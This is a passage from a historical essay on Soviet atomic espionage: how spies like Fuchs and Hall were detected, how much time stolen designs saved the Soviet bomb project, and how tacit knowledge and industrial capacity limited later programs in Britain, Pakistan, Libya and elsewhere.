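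Fuchs did not know Gold's name but described him well. The FBI already suspected Gold of industrial espionage, and he confessed when agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He remembered the apartment in Albuquerque, which led the FBI to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that there would never have been a Rosenberg case if Gold had not been sent to both Fuchs and Greenglass. That may be true of the trial, but the decrypted telegrams contained a good deal about Rosenberg, including his wife's first name, so the FBI might well have identified him anyway and then lacked a witness.

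### Why the United States never charged Hall

A telegram of 12 November 1944 gave Hall's real name, and analysts could then connect him with the cover name in later messages. The codebreakers had identified him by 1949. FBI agents questioned him for three hours in March 1951, and he denied everything. The bureau in effect gave up the case in February 1952.

In an August 1950 memo, AFSA, the military codebreaking agency that then ran Venona, explained that the FBI could not yet arrest Hall or Sax because nothing outside the decrypted messages showed what they had done (AFSA 1950). Gold could not provide that evidence because he had never been Hall's courier.

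The Nation disputes this explanation. William Weisband, a Soviet spy among the codebreakers, had already told Moscow about Venona, so keeping it secret protected less than it seemed to. The government had also charged Ethel Rosenberg to put pressure on her husband, and could have threatened Hall's wife in the same way. The Nation argues that the Air Force more likely protected Hall for the sake of his brother Edward, who was designing its missile engines. Edward was promoted soon after the FBI interviewed him in June 1951.

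The point about Weisband is good, but prosecutors had Greenglass and Gold as witnesses in the Rosenberg case and no comparable witness against Hall. AFSA also described the lack of evidence more than four months before the FBI wrote to the Air Force about Hall's brother Edward, and The Nation cites no document in which the Air Force asked the bureau to stop. Edward's work may have made the FBI readier to drop the case, but the lack of evidence is enough to explain why it brought no charges.

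Russian intelligence kept protecting Hall into the 1990s. Retired KGB officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whose biography did not match Hall's. Klehr and Haynes consider Perseus a deliberate invention. Hall's name became public when the US government released the first Venona translations in July 1995.

### The delays in detection

The table shows when each spy began working for Moscow, which in some cases was before they had access to atomic secrets, and when Western authorities or historians identified them. Several dates are approximate.

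| Spy | Began | Identified | Years between | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | 1945 | 1945 | less than 1 | 1946 |
| Hall | 1944 | 1949 | 5 | 1995 |
| Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 | 6 | 1950 |
| Fuchs | 1941 or 1942 | 1949 | 7 or 8 | 1950 |
| Seborer | by 1945 | 1955 | about 10 | 2019 |
| Koval | about 1940 | 1950s | 10 or more | 2007 |
| Norwood | 1937 | 1992 (suspected from 1965) | 55 | 1999 |
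| McNutt | 1944 | 2009 | 65 | 2009 |

Only May's case came to light within a year, and only because of a defector. By the time the FBI had a lead on Seborer, he had left the country with his brother's family and settled in the Soviet bloc. The bureau investigated quietly because open questioning could have exposed its informant, who was reporting on the leaders of the American Communist Party. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015. Historians revealed his spying four years later, as The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. Koval became widely known in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

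Meanwhile, officials repeatedly thought they had found all the spies. AFSA's August 1950 memo reported that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the ring, then mentioned that Hall and Sax were at the University of Chicago. In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy listed Fuchs, May and Greenglass as the three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on. It ranked Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled east in 1950, as the second most damaging after Fuchs, but conceded that he might have betrayed nothing before he left. Its list omitted Hall, McNutt, Koval, Seborer and Norwood.

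Today's list is probably incomplete too. Some cover names in the decrypted telegrams have still not been matched to real people, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* includes an unidentified spy who supplied data on plutonium.

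## How the Soviet bomb project used what its spies sent

The report that Cairncross took from London reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody there acted on it for most of a year. It came from the MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked whether a uranium bomb was feasible. They had concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough, and that Britain could produce it within two or three years. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian gives two reasons for the delay. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years could not stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap, because the material from the spies in Britain looked too good to be true.

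Soviet physicists were better placed to judge the MAUD report. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the British figure. The British and Soviet calculations both built on the same published paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls. Germany invaded before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their result. But Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet bomb project, did not see the report until the autumn of 1942.

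### Kurchatov reads the intelligence

Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports with making the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. At first this interest produced little. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad. A progress memo from early 1943, published by the Wilson Center, shows that the scientists were supposed to separate some uranium-235 by 1 March but had not yet built the plant to do it.

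Kurchatov doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war, but the intelligence persuaded him that one was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In March 1943 he wrote two evaluations by hand for Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. They were 14 and 8 pages long, according to an article by Khariton and a colleague that Libmonster reproduces. Kurchatov compared the stolen data with Soviet results and ranked the lines of research. The Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book of the same name, quotes him telling Pervukhin that the material allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

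Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and other physicists then investigated them independently. Some believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, and Kurchatov acquired a great reputation for scientific intuition. The Soviet Union thus compartmentalized the stolen secrets much as the Americans had. This protected the spies, but it made Soviet scientists repeat work that the Americans had already done.

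The project stayed small for the rest of the war. In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of the uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took charge at the end of that year and the work sped up, but Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the project employed 1,000 people at most. In May the two men asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Fuchs and Hall were sending their best material by then, but the project was far too small to build a bomb from it.

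### Beria's distrust

A KGB officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly recalled that Beria suspected disinformation from the beginning and thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work that had no future.

Beria distrusted his own scientists too. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that when Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium plant, he asked whether a piece of metal was really plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. After the 1949 test, Beria drove to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

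Soviet scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labor". Holloway doesn't believe the list existed, but the story shows that the scientists thought their lives were at stake. They had good reason to check the spies' data before relying on it, even when two spies had reported the same thing.

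The spies sent a great deal of material to check. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions one batch of about 3,000 pages that Kurchatov reviewed after going through a large earlier collection.

### The decision to copy the plutonium bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build the bomb and made the project the country's top priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the project in one way or another, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

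Khariton, who became head of the new weapons laboratory in the spring of 1946, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly and had information about its design. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites, the historian Michael Gordin writes that Stalin chose the American path as the "fastest" and "most reliable". The scientists probably did not copy every detail, since an exact copy would have cost more.

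Producing plutonium also made better use of scarce uranium. Medvedev explains in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that fuel contained 0.71 percent uranium-235 when it entered the reactor and 0.69 percent when it left. An enrichment plant could therefore use the same uranium again. The project built such a plant but got no highly enriched uranium from it until 1951. According to Holloway, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb if the plant had produced highly enriched uranium earlier.

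Fuchs's most valuable contribution may have been a warning that spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split without being struck by a neutron, rules out a gun-type plutonium bomb. This was new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Without the warning, they might have spent years on a design that could not work.

Kurchatov originally planned to have the bomb ready in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss that date. The Soviets exploded the bomb on 29 August 1949, about two years late, but Americans were still shocked at how quickly they had built it.

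### What the Smyth Report added

The Soviets learned about the American project from the *Smyth Report* as well as from spies. American officials published the report in August 1945 because they thought the public had a right to know about the bomb, and that the Soviets could easily get most of the information anyway. They also hoped that one approved account would prevent worse leaks by showing journalists and former employees what they could discuss.

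Soviet readers learned from the Smyth Report how large the American effort had been and which methods had worked. Gordin points out that they could also guess from its omissions which methods had probably failed. Fuchs and Hall had already told the Soviets about implosion, the main omission. Neither Groves nor his critics knew how many of the report's gaps the spies had filled.

Kurchatov could also share the *Smyth Report* with his own scientists, from whom he had to hide the stolen reports. Its publication in August 1945 makes it harder to estimate what the spies achieved, because stealing information that the book later revealed helped the Soviets only to the extent that they could use it before then.

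### Estimates of the time saved

In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early public estimate that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Wanganui Chronicle, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, 1950). Dean was well placed to judge what Fuchs had known, but he had little evidence about the Soviet project, and his figure covers Fuchs alone.

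Later estimates from the Soviet side are similar. The molecular biologist Max Perutz collected some in a 1987 London Review of Books article. A former head of East Germany's nuclear research institute thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets two years. Russian physicists had told Peierls it was one to two years. Perutz was skeptical of these figures because research doesn't advance at a steady rate. He thought the Soviets could have lost many years to a single wrong measurement, as the Germans had.

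In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved roughly two to three years. He based this on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering, and on how far Soviet scientists had got before the German invasion. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes his estimate as a subjective guess that deserves some weight because he knew the Soviet program well.

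Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time. He argues that the Soviets had to work so hard to check and adapt the spies' data that they may have used up whatever time they gained. But he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't show whether the easier design work brought the test forward.

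The people involved had reputations to defend. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia in the 1990s over whether the scientists or the intelligence services deserved credit for the bomb. Shamberg (2001) complains in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that some Russian publications presented KGB spies as its fathers. The estimates that Perutz collected came from physicists, who had some reason to understate the spies' contribution.

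American forecasts are no better for measuring how much time espionage saved the Soviet project. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet test, almost four years later than the actual one. The forecasters had not explicitly allowed for espionage, but Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that they also failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force the economy to serve the project. Many kept predicting a test in "five years" as the years passed.

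### When a stolen design saves nothing

A simple critical-path model helps to sort out these estimates. A country can't test a bomb until it has both a design and the material to put in it:

finish date = the later of (design ready, material ready) + assembly and testing

The numbers below are purely illustrative, in years from the start of a program.

| Case | Design ready | Material ready | Assembly and testing | Finish |
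|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own design | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Stolen design | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Stolen design, then two years of checks | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Own design, after a long wrong turn | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

In the second case, the thief saves two years of design work but still finishes on the same day, because the material isn't ready until year 4. For the same reason, two years of checking wouldn't delay the finish. Gordin's argument about checking therefore matters only if the checks delayed the slowest part of the project. If the program would otherwise have taken a long wrong turn, the stolen design cuts five years from the design work but brings the finish forward by only two.

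In the model, reducing uncertainty can also reduce the average time to a bomb. Suppose a country's own design is equally likely to take two years or six. The average is four, the same as for the material. A slow design delays the bomb, but a quick one doesn't bring it forward because the country must still wait for the material. The country therefore finishes after either 4.5 or 6.5 years, an average of 5.5. With a stolen design it always finishes after 4.5 years, which saves a year on average. If Gordin is right that the spies removed much of the uncertainty, they probably reduced the expected time as well.

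### The Soviet reactors and their uranium

Obtaining uranium was the slow part of the Soviet project. Kurchatov needed about 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. According to Medvedev, he began with 700 grams of powder. Donkeys carried ore down mountain paths from the Central Asian mines in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Those mines supplied enough concentrate in 1947 for almost 25 tonnes of metal. When workers loaded the first production reactor in 1948, most of its uranium came from captured German stocks and from mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany.

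One of those captured stocks may have saved the Soviet project as much time as Dean thought Fuchs did. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. By Khariton's account, Kurchatov said the find brought the experimental reactor forward by a year. The Atomic Heritage Foundation dates that reactor's first chain reaction to 25 December 1946.

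The production reactor began its chain reaction on 10 June 1948, according to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011). The fuel had to stay in the reactor for about 100 days and then cool for another 30 to 40 before chemists could start extracting the plutonium. The reactor leaked so often that its operators shut it down in January 1949, replaced the tubes lining its channels and restarted it on 26 March. Holloway remembers the shutdown as lasting a year, but Diakov's dates are more specific. The chemists produced the first plutonium metal on 16 April, and the test followed four and a half months later. The project had no second production reactor until 1950.

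The shutdown may not have delayed the bomb. The reactor had made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, more than twice the amount in the American test device, so extracting the plutonium may have been the slower step. In either case, a lack of material held up the project. Gordin likewise names the uranium shortage, the run-down state of heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy as the main causes of delay.

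How much time the stolen design saved then depends on whether Soviet scientists could have produced their own by April 1949. Los Alamos took less than two and a half years from Oppenheimer's appointment to the Trinity test. If Khariton's laboratory had worked at the same speed from the spring of 1946, it would have finished in the autumn of 1948, and the stolen design would have saved no time.

The laboratory would probably have been slower, because without Fuchs it would have learned about spontaneous fission only after a Soviet reactor had made some plutonium to measure. The design would then have had to wait for the plutonium too, which the simple model leaves out. If the laboratory had discovered the problem in mid-1947 and then needed two to four years to develop implosion, the design would have been ready between mid-1949 and mid-1951. The theft would then have saved between a few months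 and a little over two years. These durations are guesses, but they show that Dean's estimate is plausible and Gordin's doubt is reasonable.

The Soviets had highly enriched uranium from 1951, and once they had enough of it they could have built a gun bomb without knowing anything about implosion. This suggests a rough upper limit on how much time they saved by stealing the implosion design. Stolen information about isotope separation may have helped them enrich the uranium, but the 1949 bomb used none of it as fuel.

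Espionage may also have helped the Soviets get plutonium sooner. The hint about natural uranium in 1943 saved their physicists from planning a reactor they had no fuel for. But the *Smyth Report* would have given them much the same hint two years later, when they still had very little uranium. Espionage seems likely to have saved the project about one year, and quite possibly two. It would have saved three only if, without it, the project had both spent a long time on a wrong design and made slow progress on enrichment.

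### Did a short saving matter in Korea?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that even a small gain changed history. It says that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene, but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. Without the spies, the war might have started later or not at all. Espionage could have had this effect even if it saved no time, since a ruler who is confident of getting a weapon soon may take more risks. Norman Moss, who wrote the biography of Fuchs that Perutz reviewed, also thought that Stalin would not have encouraged the invasion without the bomb.

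There are good reasons to doubt this. A weapon can deter only an enemy who knows about it, yet the Soviet government kept its test secret until President Truman announced it. Holloway takes this secrecy, and the misleading Soviet statements that followed, as signs that Stalin did not think the test had made his country secure. The Soviet Union did not yet have a significant nuclear force, and its test did not stop the United States from intervening in Korea. Stalin had also taken serious risks before he had a bomb, most obviously when he blockaded Berlin in 1948. Fuchs may have helped embolden him then by reporting how few bombs the Americans had.

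Stalin's calculations also changed for other reasons. The Communists won the civil war in China in 1949, after he had refused and before he consented, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of that victory from the effect of the bomb.

The timing is also close. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If espionage saved less than ten months, the Soviet Union would have had its bomb before the invasion even without spies. If it saved a year, the low end of Dean's estimate, the test without spies would have come two months after the invasion.

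## Why stolen designs need skilled people and industry

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the scientists who received it still needed a large laboratory to make use of it. When Yulii Khariton asked for 70 people to staff that laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes him in *Knowing Machines* (1996) as writing that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Khariton had a reason to play down the spies' help, because he wanted his scientists to get the credit. The British had no such reason, and they had much the same experience when they tried to copy the same bomb.

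### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared state planning of science, which he associated with Hitler and Stalin. He reasoned that a government could not sensibly direct researchers' work if their knowledge was too personal for it to possess.

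Historians and sociologists kept the idea, mostly without the politics. Dennis gives the cyclotron as one example. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but physicists elsewhere often couldn't build one until they brought in one of Lawrence's students.

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be built into equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built a machine that carries out the procedure, and laboratory staff need only some training to run it.

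Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They think this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. This would explain why earlier studies found that firms doing their own research also make better use of other people's. For espionage, it implies that stolen papers help a state most in fields where it is already strong, as the Soviet Union was in nuclear physics, because skilled readers can often work out what the papers leave out.

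### What the weapons designers said

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to the bomb. They argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgment that experienced designers pass on in person. If every country stopped designing and testing for about two generations, that judgment might die out, and anyone who wanted a bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it.

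Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. The first plan for Los Alamos called for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

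MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines simulating an explosion. One designer said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction of explosive power was pretty good if the test came within 25 percent of it. They relied on experience to tell them which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

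The factories had a similar problem. According to a former official account quoted in the article, workers "learn how to bridge the gaps in specifications". Parts often arrived with small scratches, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test them all. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, therefore judged which defects mattered, handling 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon.

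There are good reasons to discount some of this testimony. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to say that judgment comes from testing and that a ban would destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This answers the charge of bias fairly well. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which small errors can ruin the result. A state trying to build its first bomb can settle for a larger design that tolerates bigger errors.

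### Successive national programs

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at how countries had built their first bombs. If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, later programs should have been quick, especially those that started with another country's design.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Veterans of an earlier program | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no |
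| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no | no evidence of it |

Every later nuclear weapons program took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though the managers of these later programs knew from the start that a bomb was possible. France had more than 750 people working on the weapon in 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium, and tripled that number within two years. The Soviet Union promised to help China, but Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew these advisers in 1960, they left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and found useful.

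These durations are weak evidence, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The countries differed, too, in wealth and in how urgently they wanted a bomb.

The test results are another problem for the theory. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every foreign program succeeded with its first test. The clearest early failures happened at Livermore, whose staff had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge. Its first two devices fizzled in 1953. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of skill. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures don't show what would have happened if it had followed a proven design.

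### Britain had the veterans but not the plant

Britain offers a better test because more than twenty members of its team had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos, working across the laboratory's divisions. After Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, the British government decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. The Los Alamos veterans wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had taken written material out of the laboratory. Even so, Britain did not test a bomb until 3 October 1952.

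Missing knowledge explains part of the delay. According to a London Review of Books review of Brian Cathcart's *Test of Greatness* (1994), William Penney, who led the project, probably understood the principles and components of a plutonium bomb but did not know how to produce plutonium in quantity or assemble it into a weapon. The veterans' knowledge of plutonium as a metal was "sketchy", according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the detailed results of many experiments had stayed in America, so the British had to repeat the work.

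Britain also lacked the factories. The first plans, drawn up in 1944, were for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. Money seems to have been a smaller problem than staffing. The London Review of Books reports that Penney's team fought Whitehall mainly for men, and that other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

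The British created some of the extra work themselves. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, as the Americans had done, and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. Penney then worried that the new procedure might cause an accident, and in September 1950 he reluctantly changed the design. His team changed it again in 1951. They had wanted an exact copy of the American bomb because they knew it worked, but after these changes they had to prove that a different design worked.

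It is hard to attribute the timing of the test to either the design or the plutonium alone. The team solved problems with both in the last year before the test, and trials of the explosives did not reassure them until the summer of 1952. The government's target of 1952 may also have influenced the timing, since people tend to use the time a deadline gives them.

Dennis points out that the British had Fuchs in person while the Soviets had only his papers. If personal contact mattered most, Britain should have built a bomb faster, but it took a year longer. The far larger Soviet workforce evidently made up for the lack of Manhattan Project veterans.

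Britain was also still far from having a dependable arsenal after a successful test. According to *First Waltz*, a history of the first British bomb to enter service, the Royal Air Force at first received hand-crafted prototypes. Engineers tested and improved the components while the weapon was in service.

### The Nth Country experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country could design a nuclear bomb without spies or veteran bomb designers. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

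According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project, the physicists had to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations", using only unclassified literature and conscientiously avoiding secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no weapons expert could give them a hint by raising an eyebrow.

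They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, although they could have finished a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner. They thought implosion had more potential for future weapons and found it a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist but said the government of a small country might have cared more about quick results.

The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. After they briefed officials around the country, James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable in power to the one at Hiroshima.

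This is strong evidence against the view that nobody can design a bomb without learning from a bomb designer. Frank said in a briefing that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The three physicists, however, had gained a good deal of understanding from a library.

However, they also had help that a poor country might lack, including Livermore's computers and its collection of unclassified reports. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) adds that when the team wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers, whose facial expressions the team could not see, calculated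 the result and sent it back. A real program would have had to run many of these experiments itself, and would have learned from them only if its equipment worked and its staff measured properly.

Nobody built the bomb either. The team assumed that their country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker. The main expense would have been producing the plutonium, at an estimated $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, including salaries for several hundred people. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was material, not scientific know-how. That seems right for the design, but producing the material also takes know-how.

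### Khan's centrifuges in Pakistan and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan brought Pakistan the technology for producing enriched uranium. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power plants. Urenco uses centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning very fast. Within a week of joining FDO, Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

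His job allowed him to see only material marked confidential. But the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* cites a report by Dutch anti-nuclear activists that he saw top-secret files on every part of the process. In late 1974 he was assigned to translate documents on the newest German-designed centrifuges, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021) finds no grounds for suspecting Khan before 1975. That August, an official at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium began approaching Urenco's suppliers for parts. In October FDO moved Khan off enrichment work, and in December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday. The Carnegie Endowment says that American intelligence officers, wanting to see what he would do, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

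Intelligence and police officials say that Khan took copied designs with him, and the Arms Control Association says he also took a list of about 100 suppliers. The Dutch government has been more careful. In a letter to parliament quoted by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, Foreign Minister Ben Bot referred to a "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen the blueprints. Bot thought the discovery of centrifuges of an old Urenco design in Iran and Libya had strengthened that suspicion. The centrifuges are good evidence because both countries had help from Khan's supply network or from Pakistan.

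In a television interview reported in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), Khan said that Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983 and had a weapon ready to test in December 1984. Khan had every reason to make himself look good, but if his dates are right, the program took a little over two years from his return to get a centrifuge working and nine years to have a bomb.

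US officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear weapon it had already tested, and Dennis cites press reports that it also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. One American official commented that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and the Pakistanis took several years to master the design.

Libya bought much of what Pakistan had stolen or made, and got far less from it. It first tried to develop centrifuges in the 1980s with a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* says he finished in 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. From 1997 Khan's network supplied complete centrifuges and parts, and from 2000 a more advanced model. Libya never put the program into operation, although Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the country had hundreds of centrifuges,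 tons of uranium feedstock, orders for 10,000 more machines and drawings of a warhead when it disclosed the program.

The most obvious difference between the two countries was their people's expertise. Pakistan had Khan himself, who had spent three and a half years around centrifuges and knew which companies made the parts. Libya had one modest nuclear research center, built with Soviet help, and the Washington Institute says a lack of expertise kept it from running even that at full capacity. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the equipment without relying on the supplier for every skill.

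Bad management may explain the difference better than time does. Libya gave up its program in December 2003, some six years after the first deliveries, while Pakistan was enriching uranium less than two and a half years after Khan came home. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that dictators who weaken their own state institutions to stay in power can't run a complicated technical program, even with a lot of foreign help. This argument fits Libya well and widens the idea of absorptive capacity, since a country may have competent engineers but no organization that notices when their work is failing.

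### How a program can make up for missing skill

Dennis, who thinks tacit knowledge matters a great deal, calls the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Iran's centrifuge program shows how a country can learn missing skills by trial and error. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that many of its centrifuges destroyed themselves for no apparent reason. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. The program lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work, a small setback, though a program may face hundreds like it.

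A government can also try to hire people who already have the skill. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for hostile states. Carrigan found that the feared exodus never happened, and that successful programs almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own students abroad and bring them home, as South Africa did when it sent five future laboratory heads to train at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. Khan's career fits this pattern, whether or not anyone planned it. Hired experts have a mixed record. The experts Libya hired left without producing a working centrifuge, but Dennis writes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

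Buying equipment replaces some skills but requires others. Iraq obtained advanced machine tools, instruments and computer programs from Western companies, and its designers produced at least five bomb designs, each better than the last. By 1991, Iraq still had neither a finished design nor enough enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people, although Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor had also closed off the route to plutonium.

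A less ambitious weapon demands less skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they found nothing to rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they were willing to take short cuts. They add that South Africa's program did this to some extent. This weakens their hope that the world could forget how to make the bomb, but it applies mainly to a state or group that already has the fissile material. An early American study by Union Carbide, which the National Security Archive has published, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly.

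The objections are therefore much stronger for design than for manufacture. Three newcomers could design a credible bomb on paper because the physics was in print and others had already shown that a bomb would work. Even the hydrogen bomb seems to have depended less on tacit skill than the atomic bomb did, since three of the four countries that followed the United States moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. Centrifuge rotors and plutonium castings are much harder to reproduce, because a drawing can specify the finished part exactly but omit most of what workers need to know to make it.

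## The W88 warhead case and the problem of proving a theft

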